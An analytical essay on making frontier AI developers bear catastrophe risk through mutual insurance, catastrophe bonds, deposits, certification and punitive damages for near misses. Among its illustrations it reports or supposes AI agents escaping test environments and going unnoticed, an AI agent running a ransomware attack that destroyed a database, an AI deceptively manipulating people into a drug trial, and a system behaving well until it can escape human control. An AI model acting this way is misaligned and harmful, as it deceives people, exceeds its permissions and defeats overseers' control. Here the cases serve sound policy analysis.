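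Even $2 billion of cover is small compared with the harm. In the release example, a developer that waited would save $10 million on a premium that exactly matched the risk. Nearly all of insurance's effect on pace would therefore have to come from the conditions that the mutual or the pool imposed.

### One insurer for every rival

If one insurer covers two competing pizza shops and refuses to insure shops whose drivers speed, both shops slow down and neither loses orders to the other. An insurer that covers competing frontier developers could slow them down in the same way. It gains nothing when one customer beats another to market, so it has no reason of its own to let any of them hurry. Trout expects insurers to raise the minimum standard across the industry in this way.

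Waiting also costs each developer less when its rivals must wait too. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost of waiting is business that rivals would take. If the insurer makes every developer run the extra quarter of tests, each loses only $0.5 billion. In the previous section, a developer worth $200 billion released its model at once, because waiting would have saved it only $1 billion in expected damages. Once its rivals have to wait as well, that saving exceeds the cost, so the developer would choose to wait even if the insurer didn't require it to.

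An insurer that covers several developers also gains when one developer's safety work protects the others. A post by LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) gives the example of making a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours. The owner tends to ignore that benefit, but an insurer covering the whole street would take it into account. Safety research is similar, since one developer may pay for a discovery that all of them can use.

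In a mutual, the developers also have a reason to watch each other. If five equal members share every loss, a test that prevents $100 million of expected claims saves the developer that runs it only $20 million. The other four together save $80 million, so they have reason to insist on the test. Members could also lend the mutual engineers with expertise that ordinary insurers lack, although a developer may not want a rival's engineer inspecting its unreleased models.

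The members of a mutual insurer might equally agree on conditions that suit them all and protect nobody else. Trout notes that under negligence a monopoly insurer may prefer low standards, because courts often judge care by industry custom. Strict liability removes that incentive. Even so, a mutual whose owners decide how long every member must test is close to the agreement between rivals that liability was meant to replace, and it could raise the same competition law problems. Unlike a voluntary pact, though, it would prevent a member from leaving and continuing to release models without finding other cover.

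### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and for AI catastrophes they have hardly any. If five developers each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, the probability that all five would go four years without one would be 82%. At 0.5% a year, it would be 90%. An insurer could therefore learn almost nothing from such a clean record about which rate is right, although the premium at 1% would be twice the premium at 0.5%. The record would also come from models that are now out of date.

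Insurers can instead build a causal model, which breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. They already use physics to estimate hurricane damage and models of disease to estimate deaths in an epidemic. For an AI agent, an insurer might estimate a 10% chance each year that it escapes its test environment, a 20% chance that nobody notices in time, and a 5% chance that it then does $20 billion of damage. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.1% chance of disaster and an expected loss of $20 million. If each of the three probabilities could be half or twice as large, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $160 million.

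This range is too wide for a fair price, but an insurer could still use the model to reward a particular precaution. Monitoring that halved the chance of a missed escape, for example, would halve the expected loss. Some of the steps in the model also happen often enough to be counted, as OpenAI's reported losses of control during tests suggest. An insurer with access to those records would have evidence about escapes even though no catastrophe had followed.

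Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government estimate losses from AI disasters the way the US Treasury does for terrorism. Each year, as part of a programme in which the government shares insurers' terrorism losses, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, insurers' estimates totalled more than $240 billion. They point out that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

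An insurer would learn from the exercise how much it might have to pay if a given disaster happened. A premium also depends on how likely the disaster is and which developer is likelier to cause it, which the insurer could not learn from the answers. But insurers do much better with dangers they have at least thought about. Trout writes that during the coronavirus pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, while insurers of other business losses were hit hard by a risk they had not noticed in their own policies.

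According to the memo on mandatory insurance, an insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one charges both the same premium. If each has $20 billion of cover, and the chance of disaster is 0.5% for the careful developer and 1% for the careless one, each might pay $150 million. The careful developer would then overpay by $50 million and the careless one would underpay by the same amount. Under a mandate, the careful developer can't legally drop its cover to avoid overpaying.

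### Losses that arrive together

An ordinary insurer relies on its customers having accidents at different times. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never have to pay more than twice that. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and one fault sets off every claim at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike showed how one fault can affect many customers at once when it disrupted about 8.5 million devices.

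Insuring the developers themselves raises a similar difficulty. An insurer with only five customers can't spread its risk over many independent companies, and the five may share techniques and therefore flaws. After a disaster, a mutual insurer would have to ask its members for money just as investors were selling shares in all of them.

Even the largest companies could reach Trout's $20 billion limit only by combining several policies. That limit is under 2% of the roughly $1.1 trillion of spare capital that he reports for American property and casualty insurers, which also have to cover home and car claims. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use about 90% of that capital. Limits on what one company can buy therefore reflect a shortage of capital as well as any caution among insurers, and a mandate can't create the missing capital.

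Developers could supply some of the insurance themselves through a mutual insurer. Five members could build a $20 billion fund by contributing $4 billion each. Anthropic could have paid that from its cash in June 2026, but a small developer could not.

### What AI companies could buy in 2026

Companies that use or sell AI have mostly relied on ordinary business policies, which may cover AI without mentioning it. The industry calls this "silent" cover, and Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, Hindustan Times reports. According to Trout, these policies probably pay for most of the small AI accidents so far, but they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Catastrophes were therefore largely uninsured even before insurers wrote exclusions for AI.

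Insurers have since begun to write exclusions for generative AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional ones in 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, Bloomberg Law reports, though few customers have yet seen them in their policies. The broker Marsh told insurers that the exclusions were a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh is paid to find cover for clients, but its complaint also shows that some large buyers will resist.

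The leading developers could buy some insurance, but far less than they might need. OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to Semafor, though that figure is disputed. In the release example, waiting would save a developer $1.5 million on a perfectly rated premium for $300 million of cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to EconoFact. This may help victims, but like a captive insurer, it brings in no outsider to judge the risk.

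Anthropic told investors in its October filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but insurers give a similar account. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the specialist AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers a policy against AI errors with limits up to $50 million.

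Testudo and Trout's employer, both linked to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, are among the new specialists trying to fill the gap. Their policies are useful mainly as evidence that someone outside the company has assessed the risk and staked money on that assessment.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also supported Trout's research, concludes that cover on the scale of billions is possible by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates. The study proposes eight things that insurers need to develop, including records of AI incidents, catastrophe models, common standards, monitoring and ways of handling claims. It warns that AI agents are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming more reliable, so incidents are growing more severe while insurers are still gathering data. For the worst disasters, such as biological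 weapons or a loss of control, the study looks beyond ordinary policies to a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

Insurance could affect executives more directly than it affects their companies. Directors' and officers' insurance protects managers who are sued personally. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to pay such a claim if the company had reported a safety problem internally. That risk might make managers take warnings seriously, but it might also encourage them to avoid putting warnings in writing.

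### Insurers that compete by asking for little

A developer that has to buy insurance will look for the insurer that interferes least. Suppose one insurer demands the extra quarter of testing and charges $100 million for $20 billion of cover. Another requires no extra testing and charges $250 million for the same cover. Waiting a quarter would lose the developer $2 billion in profit, which brings the total cost of the first offer to $2.1 billion, so it takes the second. The lenient insurer expects to pay out $200 million and keeps a margin of $50 million. Both companies' choices make financial sense, and the developer releases its model on the same day as it would have without the mandate.

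Insurers may also charge too little. In a new market they want customers and data, so Trout expects them to sell small policies cheaply, do little modelling and wait for claims to come in. He also cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are sceptical of using insurers as regulators. They argue that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen. These are Trout's main reasons for wanting a single mutual or pool, and they suggest that a mandate would do little about racing if developers could shop around.

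Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurers, doubt that insurers could tell how risky one AI company is compared with another. Cyber insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information from coming out. Trout concedes that AI premiums might depend mostly on crude facts such as a company's size or the sector it sells to. He replies that even a crude premium makes a company pay now for some of its future harm, which could lead it to deploy less AI. But a premium based on size would not fall if the developer spent another quarter testing, so it would not specifically discourage haste.

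Some people want AI insurance because it could speed up adoption. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build an insurance market for this purpose. Businesses that can insure against a model's mistakes will probably buy more of it, which makes being first to sell it more valuable. A mandate limited to catastrophes caused by frontier developers would avoid much of this effect, but a broad one covering everyday errors could make winning the race more valuable while giving developers little reason to wait.

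## Catastrophe bonds and money posted before release

Insurers have limited capital, and few want to risk much of it on AI. Hedge funds and other investors have far more capital, and a catastrophe bond lets them bet on whether a particular disaster will happen. According to Morningstar's *Catastrophe Bond Fund Guide*, the market began in the late 1990s, after two hurricanes and a California earthquake left insurers struggling to pay claims.

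### From sale to repayment

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $200 million of protection against a very large hurricane. The insurer, called the bond's sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond. Investors pay the vehicle $200 million, which it puts into safe assets such as short-term government debt. The investors receive the interest on those assets and a yearly coupon from the insurer.

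The contract defines a trigger, such as a hurricane that costs the insurer more than $1 billion. If that happens, the vehicle gives the insurer some or all of the $200 million, and the investors lose that amount. If the bond's term, usually three to five years, ends without such a hurricane, the investors get their money back.

The vehicle already holds the money, so the insurer does not have to collect it after the disaster, and the insurer's creditors can't seize it. Both features would be useful for an AI developer, whose market value might collapse just as victims filed their claims. But every dollar of cover needs a dollar in the vehicle, whereas an ordinary insurer can promise more than it holds. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these bonds, says in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* that traditional reinsurers can take on more risk for this reason.

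Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to the home page of the trade news site Artemis, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. The usual measure of a bond's price is its multiple, which is the coupon (excluding interest on the safe assets that back the bond) divided by the expected yearly loss. In Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), new bonds had an average multiple of 2.29 and an average coupon of 6.63%. At those averages, the sponsor of a $100 million bond paid about $6.6 million a year for protection with an expected payout of about $2.9 million a year.

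Most catastrophe bonds cover storms and earthquakes, but investors will accept some risks that people create. *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever* (Evans, 2026) describes a $67.5 million bond that covers terrorism in the United States. Cyberattack bonds, the closest equivalent to an AI bond, cost more than hurricane bonds. Artemis puts the average multiple of three cyber bonds that the insurer Beazley sponsored in 2024 at 10.7. Beazley's next bonds had multiples between 5.1 and 8.5, while property bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. A multiple of five is therefore a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, guess for a bond that covers AI disasters.

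Investors in cyber bonds already have to think about AI. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds could withstand the turbulence caused by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. But insurers sponsor these bonds, so if a new model makes cyberattacks more likely, the insurers pay the higher coupon, and the developer pays nothing unless it has to sponsor its own bond.

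### Two proposals for AI

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, propose that AI developers use catastrophe bonds to cover extreme harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages the power grid. Developers might buy this protection voluntarily, or regulators could require it as a condition of a licence.

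Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on how safely it works. An independent body would measure each developer's safety with a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating. Developers would have to publish risk data and admit outside auditors. For the first bonds, Reti and Weil guess that the expected loss would be 2% a year. They add four to six times that amount to compensate for the uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10–14% of the sum covered.

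Reti and Weil estimate the size of the first bonds from what developers might be willing to spend. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. In June 2026, Anthropic had more than 250 times $500 million in cash and short-term investments, so a bond of that size would protect a rich developer from a loss it could easily pay.

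A separate design, the AI risk bond, covers failures of today's systems, such as a model exploiting a loophole in its instructions or repeatedly giving false answers where accuracy matters. The developer would choose its own trigger before the sale, and auditors would rate the developer's risk management. If the trigger event occurred, investors' money would go directly to victims.

The design comes with a model of how risk would set the yield, the return that investors demand. The AI system has an uncertain effect on the world, which can be good or bad. Investors believe that its average is μ and that its uncertainty is s, and they lose everything if the effect is worse than a trigger level τ. The chance they assign to losing is:

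p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

If μ is 0, s is 1 and τ is −4.6, the chance is 1%. A developer can reduce it to about 0.6% either by making its system safer, which raises μ to 0.5, or by explaining the system better, which lowers s to 0.9. Investors accept a lower yield in either case, so the bond rewards both safety and openness.

The developer's third option is to move the trigger threshold τ from −4.6 to −5.1. The chance of a payout again falls to 0.6%, but the system is exactly as dangerous as before and the victims of a moderate disaster get nothing. The design relies on investors to demand a higher yield when the trigger is weak. They may do so if the trigger is vague, because investors dislike surprises. But they lose money when a bond pays out, so they should welcome a clear trigger that almost nothing can set off. If the bonds are meant to protect the public, someone other than the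 developer and the investors has to choose the trigger.

### Three kinds of trigger

A catastrophe bond can pay out when the sponsor's own losses pass a limit, when the whole industry's losses do, or when an instrument records an event such as an earthquake of a certain strength. According to Artemis, 81% of the money raised in the second quarter of 2026 went into bonds tied to the sponsor's losses, 15% into those tied to industry losses and 3% into those tied to a measured event. For an AI developer, the sponsor's losses would mostly be the damages that courts award against it.

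An attack reported in July 2026 illustrates how each trigger would work. *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, describes what the security firm Sysdig believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The agent got in through a flaw that already had a fix and through login details that nobody had changed. It took more than 600 actions, corrected its own mistakes within seconds, and encrypted and then destroyed a company's database. It did not keep the key, so paying a ransom would not have recovered the data.

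Only one company lost its database. Suppose someone sends copies of such an agent to 5,000 companies with the same weakness, causing $20 billion of damage. The agent runs on a model whose developer has sponsored a $1 billion bond.

#### Court awards

If the bond depends on court awards, it pays only for harm that a court has blamed on the developer. This is the most accurate trigger, but the cases might take longer than the bond's three-year term. The court might also decide that the developer owes nothing, because a criminal launched the attack and the victims had not fixed a known flaw. The investors would then get their money back, and the victims would get nothing from the bond. If the developer settled privately, there would be no award. The contract could count settlements, but the developer could then settle generously with the investors' money, so the investors would dispute the amounts.

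#### Measured events

A $1 billion bond might pay out when an agent running on the developer's model enters the computers of 1,000 organisations with no person directing it. It could pay within weeks, but the investors would point out that somebody started the agent, and the victims could not see what instructions it had. The bond would pay nothing if the agent entered the computers of only 900 organisations, even if all of them were hospitals, yet the investors would lose $1 billion if it looked around 1,000 networks and damaged none of them.

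#### Industry losses

A trigger set at $10 billion of total AI damage across the industry would avoid the question of whose model was responsible. It would also pay the developer $1 billion if the agent ran on a rival's model and the developer owed nothing. Reti and Weil accept that sharing the consequences this way weakens each company's incentive to be careful, though they think the surcharge would help.

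Someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, since human criminals might exploit the same flaw in the same weeks. The index might also miss most of the damage. The bond market's standard loss data comes largely from insurers, many of which now exclude harm from generative AI. If insurers had covered only $4 billion of the $20 billion in damage, an index of insured losses would stay below the trigger.

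#### Writing the definition

A commenter on the proposal in AI Frontiers' newsletter asked what would count if an AI tricked a person into helping it or AIs from different companies worked together. Insurers have started to write definitions. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized businesses a policy built around an "AI Incident", according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The definition covers AI systems that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data or produce inaccurate or unsafe output. A definition this broad can work when claims are small, but investors with $1 billion at stake would contest its terms.

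Artemis reports that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 did not harm cyber bonds but raised the question of how far they cover incidents without malicious intent. The attack on Hugging Face would be even harder to classify, because OpenAI's agents in some sense broke in deliberately, but OpenAI did not intend them to.

Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured event could freeze the money in a separate account, and the vehicle would pay it out once a court had confirmed liability. This would keep the bond from expiring during a lawsuit. However, victims would have to wait as long as under a court trigger, and the money would not be frozen if the instruments missed the event.

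### What a safer model would save

Suppose a developer sponsors a $1 billion bond with a 1% chance each year that the trigger releases all the money. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If investors charge five times the expected loss, the developer pays them $50 million a year. If another three months of testing halves the risk, the payment falls to $25 million a year, but the delay costs the developer $2 billion in profit.

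To make the delay worthwhile within a year, the bond would have to be 80 times larger, or $80 billion, which is more than investors have put into all the world's catastrophe bonds. If the bond ran for three years and the risk stayed lower throughout, the developer would save $75 million on the $1 billion bond, still under 4% of the cost of waiting. A higher multiple would strengthen the incentive, because the developer would pay more for each unit of risk. At the multiple of 10.7 that Beazley paid in 2024, halving the risk would save about $54 million a year.

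The developer would save even this much only if the coupon changed with the risk. The price of a bond with a fixed coupon reflects what investors believed on the day of the sale. If the developer released a more dangerous model two months later, it would pay the same coupon, and the investors would carry the extra risk. Reti and Weil's surcharge is meant to prevent this, but an index that auditors updated once a year would not show whether a particular model had been tested for three months or six.

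Few existing catastrophe bonds reward precautions. Hintze (2025), in *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds*, reports that an association of insurers in North Carolina sold a $600 million bond in February 2025 that encouraged measures to reduce storm damage. It was the first of its kind to sell, after several failed attempts. Storm precautions are also much easier to inspect than an AI developer's safeguards.

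### What a public price could add

Insurance premiums are usually private, but if frontier developers had to sponsor catastrophe bonds, outsiders could compare the coupons. If one developer paid 5% and its closest rival paid 9%, the rival's directors would have to explain the difference to shareholders. If a company's coupon jumped when it brought a release forward, victims who later sued could use the jump to help show that the directors had been warned.

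Lenders could have a larger effect than the bond. If a developer had borrowed $40 billion and its lenders responded to the higher coupon by charging another quarter of a percentage point, it would pay them an extra $100 million a year. That is four times what it would save on the coupon by halving the risk, though still a small part of $2 billion. A regulator could attach stronger consequences to the coupon, for example by inspecting any developer whose coupon rose above a set level, or by delaying its next release.

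However, a coupon is a noisy measure of danger. The average multiple for new bonds in the second quarter fell from 4.82 in 2023 to 2.29 in 2026, as investors competed to buy them. On a $1 billion bond with a 1% expected loss, that would cut the yearly coupon from $48 million to $23 million with no change in the risk. An outsider might think the developer had become twice as safe. Comparing several developers' coupons on the same day would remove much of this error, but only if their bonds had the same trigger.

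Catastrophe bonds also trade rarely, and Morningstar warns that their market prices can therefore differ a lot from their underlying value. Mondaq reports that sponsors increasingly combine storm and cyber risks in one bond. If an insurer added AI risk to such a bond, nobody could tell how much of the coupon was for that risk.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not understand the trigger. Under a mandate, a failed sale would stop the release, as an insurer's refusal would, but investors may be less likely than insurers to refuse outright. If they put the yearly risk at 5% and wanted ten times the expected loss, the developer would pay $500 million a year on a $1 billion bond, a quarter of what it would lose by waiting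 three months.

### Why investors might demand more

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane rarely coincides with a stock market crash. A major AI disaster probably would, because AI companies make up so much of the market's value. A fund that held AI catastrophe bonds would then lose money on them just as its shares fell. It would therefore want a higher coupon, and careful and careless developers alike would pay the extra.

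Reti and Weil suggest that investors could buy AI bonds and also bet against technology shares, so that a disaster that cost them the bond would earn them money on the bet. This could work for a few hedge funds but could not protect all investors at once, because somebody has to take the other side of every bet.

Investors also know less than the sponsor, and a developer would be keenest to sell a bond when it knew the risk was higher than buyers believed. This matters less for hurricanes, since investors can study the same weather data as the insurer. Cyber bonds are a somewhat encouraging precedent. The rating agency AM Best, quoted in Artemis, thinks multiples may have fallen because sponsors told investors more about their customers, pricing and models. But those sponsors were insurers describing other companies' risks. A developer would have more reason to withhold information, since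 it would be describing its own mistakes to people who might later testify against it.

A deductible might reassure bond buyers, because the developer would lose money whenever they did. Adding one would also restrain the developer more than the bond alone would.

### Whose money is at stake

Tan writes that either a catastrophe bond or an escrow account could hold the money that a company forfeits by deploying without a safety certificate. But only the escrow account would hold the company's own money. Investors fund a catastrophe bond, and it pays the sponsor or people the sponsor would otherwise have to compensate. If a developer with a $1 billion bond owed $3 billion after a disaster, the investors would cover the first $1 billion and the developer would pay the other $2 billion.

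A bond also could not use the trigger Tan wants, the release of a model without a certificate, because the developer could set off the payout whenever it liked. The payout would reward the developer for breaking the rule if the $1 billion went to it, or make investors pay the developer's fine if the money went to the government. Sensible investors would buy such a bond only at a ruinously high coupon.

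The table compares these arrangements for $1 billion, again assuming that an extra quarter of testing cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It also assumes that the developer can pay damages in full and that the extra testing earns it the certificate.

| Arrangement | Who loses the $1 billion | Developer's saving from waiting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages, no bond | Developer | 5 |
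| Bond with a fixed coupon | Investors | 0 |
| Bond whose coupon follows the risk | Investors | 25 a year |
| Deposit, lost after a disaster | Developer, on top of damages | 5 |
| Deposit, lost on release without a certificate | Developer | 1,000 |

With a fixed coupon, the bond makes the developer slightly less careful, as flat-premium insurance from the first dollar does. If the coupon rises and falls with the risk, the bond gives the developer a stronger incentive to be careful than the damages would have, because investors charge several times the expected loss. The bond is more useful for a developer that couldn't pay the damages, because the coupon would be all it pays for harm beyond its assets.

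A deposit that the developer loses if it releases without certification works far better than any of these, because the loss is certain. A deposit of $2.1 billion would persuade the developer in the example to wait, whereas a catastrophe bond would have to cover about $80 billion. Maintaining the deposit would cost the developer only about $126 million a year if the money earned 4% in safe assets and could have earned 10% in the business. Anthropic could have paid the deposit more than 60 times over in June 2026. A small developer might be unable to raise the money, so the rule could leave the race to the richest firms.

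A deposit like this is closer to the bonds that governments require of oil drillers to guarantee cleanup than to a catastrophe bond, in which investors bet on whether a disaster will happen. It provides little for victims, because a developer that waits for its certificate gets the money back even if the certified model later causes harm. A government that wanted both restraint and compensation would need to combine the deposit with insurance or a catastrophe bond.

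### Who would issue the certificate

Tan acknowledges that a forfeit can't work without safety certification that outsiders can check. Reti and Weil's index needs something similar. They point to METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An industry body could combine their methods into one index. But a test that finds a dangerous ability does not give the probability of a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one release in 200 ends in disaster, a certifier would need about 600 comparable releases with no disasters. In practice, the certificate could only confirm that the developer had run certain tests and installed certain safeguards.

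The deposit would then enforce only the certifier's list of tests. If the list was out of date, a developer could pass every test, release a dangerous model and keep its deposit. The certifier would also come under pressure, because each quarter it spent on certification would cost the developer $2 billion. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they rate usually pay them. A neutral body could assign certifiers in rotation from an approved pool and forbid them to sell the developer any other services. That would prevent a developer from shopping around for a lenient certifier, but it would not speed up certification.

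The rule would also have to say when a developer needs the certificate. If the deposit were tied to release, OpenAI would not have lost it over the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was internal. To cover such cases, the rule would have to require a certificate before a developer let a new model act on its own in training or testing. The certifier would then have to judge an unfinished model that changed from week to week.

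## Charging for harm that no court could collect

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The accident adds $10 million to the expected harm and the catastrophe adds $100 million. If a court could make the developer pay for the accident but could collect nothing after the catastrophe, the developer's expected liability cost would be only $10 million.

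Researchers have proposed four ways to charge for the missing $100 million. Courts could add it to the damages for smaller accidents, rival developers could pay what the responsible one cannot, the government could collect a fee in advance, or taxpayers could back private insurers.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's loss to punish or deter. If a model caused an accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for the risk of the worse outcome too. In the example, only one release in 100 leads to the accident, so the court has to add $10 billion in punitive damages ($100 million divided by 1%). A 1% chance of paying $11 billion in total comes to $110 million on average, the same as the expected harm. In Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the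 goal is for expected damages to equal expected harm.

Weil's example of a near miss is an AI system that recruits people for a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. He thinks the deceit reveals a danger much larger than the injuries.

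He sets the award with a formula:

Punitive award = N × (C ÷ T) × (E ÷ A)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, C is the victim's compensation, and T is the total compensation the developer could have expected to pay for all accidents. In the example, N × (C ÷ T) is $100 million × ($1 billion ÷ $10 million), or $10 billion. E measures how much the precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of uncollectable harm, and A is the average of E over all accidents. E is 1 if halving the accident risk also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%.

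Suppose the model could cause two kinds of $1 billion accident, each with a 1% chance. In one, an agent escapes from its test environment (E = 1), and in the other, the model makes bookkeeping errors (E = 0.2). The developer would owe an extra $8.3 billion in punitive damages for the escape and $1.7 billion for the errors. It still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, but it gains more by preventing escapes than by preventing errors.

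Punitive damages for near misses could persuade a developer to wait. A developer worth $200 billion might be able to halve a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster by testing for another quarter, at a cost of $2 billion. Under ordinary strict liability, testing would cut its expected damages by only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns. The other $800 billion of harm is uncollectable and has an expected cost of $8 billion without the test. If the model also had a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion near miss, a court would have to add $80 billion in punitive damages to the near miss to cover that $8 billion. The test would halve the chance of a near miss too, saving the developer another $4 billion in expected punitive damages, so it would wait.

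A large award would also make victims more willing to sue. Hugging Face did not think a long legal fight with OpenAI was worthwhile, but it might have if a court could have made OpenAI pay for the harm its agents could have caused.

### How a jury would find the number

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says that expert witnesses for each side would argue about the size of the risk and the jury would choose a figure. The jury would have to decide what risk the developer should have seen when it trained and released the model. Weil thinks a rough estimate is good enough if juries don't consistently err in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

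But juries' errors do not average out if the developer can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, but half of all juries would award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. A developer that could pay at most $132 billion would pay $10 billion or $132 billion, an average of $71 billion.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that Weil's awards would be a noisy signal, and that a developer might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Weil's awards would make this worse, because most of the evidence about what might have happened would come from the developer's own tests. An internal study that raised the estimated risk tenfold could raise the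 award tenfold.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without preventing a catastrophe. If juries always added $10 billion in punitive damages for a certain kind of accident, a developer that halved its accidents would save $50 million in expected punitive damages even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil accepts this possibility in an exchange below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article. He would address it by giving E a lot of weight in the formula, but a jury would find E even harder to estimate than the risk.

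An economic model by Chen supports part of Weil's idea. In the model, making AI companies pay more for ordinary losses than the actual harm can improve outcomes when extreme losses are too large to charge for. But when research can specifically reduce the extreme risk, no liability rule gives the best result, and regulation that limits the risk can do better.

### What the Supreme Court allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil says that no precedent exists for calculating them from harm that did not happen. Some rushed releases might count as reckless. Ramakrishnan describes lawsuits over suicides which allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its model GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day, squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If a plaintiff proved that, a jury could award punitive damages under existing law,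 but it could not simply add the expected cost of a catastrophe to them.

The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award against an insurer where the compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's award in the opening example is ten times the compensation, just over that ratio. The $80 billion award is 80 times the compensation. If a court cut it to $9 billion, testing would save the developer only $0.45 billion in expected punitive damages. Adding the $1 billion it saves by protecting its own assets brings the total to $1.45 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of waiting, so the developer would release now.

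Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) is a bigger obstacle. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who are not part of the case. Jurors may consider the danger to others when they judge how bad the conduct was, and they may consider harm that the plaintiff narrowly escaped. But nearly all of Weil's $1 trillion would fall on strangers. (The award itself, 97 times the compensation, later survived because of a dispute over jury instructions, so the ratio is not an absolute limit.)

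Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to make the changes he wants. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and it could announce the rule before the first accident, which a court cannot do. A statute could not override the constitution, but a legislature might avoid the problem in Philip Morris by charging a civil fine after a near miss, since the state can act for everyone who was in danger. A fine would also avoid awarding $80 billion to one victim.

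### When nothing small goes wrong first

Punitive damages work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. In the AXRP interview, he puts the largest current policies at about $10 billion, so courts could charge for a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in harm. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

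Near misses may be rare for the most worrying kinds of disaster. The AI system in the drug trial revealed its deceit while the stakes were low. Weil points out that a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Similarly, a terrorist who used a model to design a disease might cause no smaller accident first.

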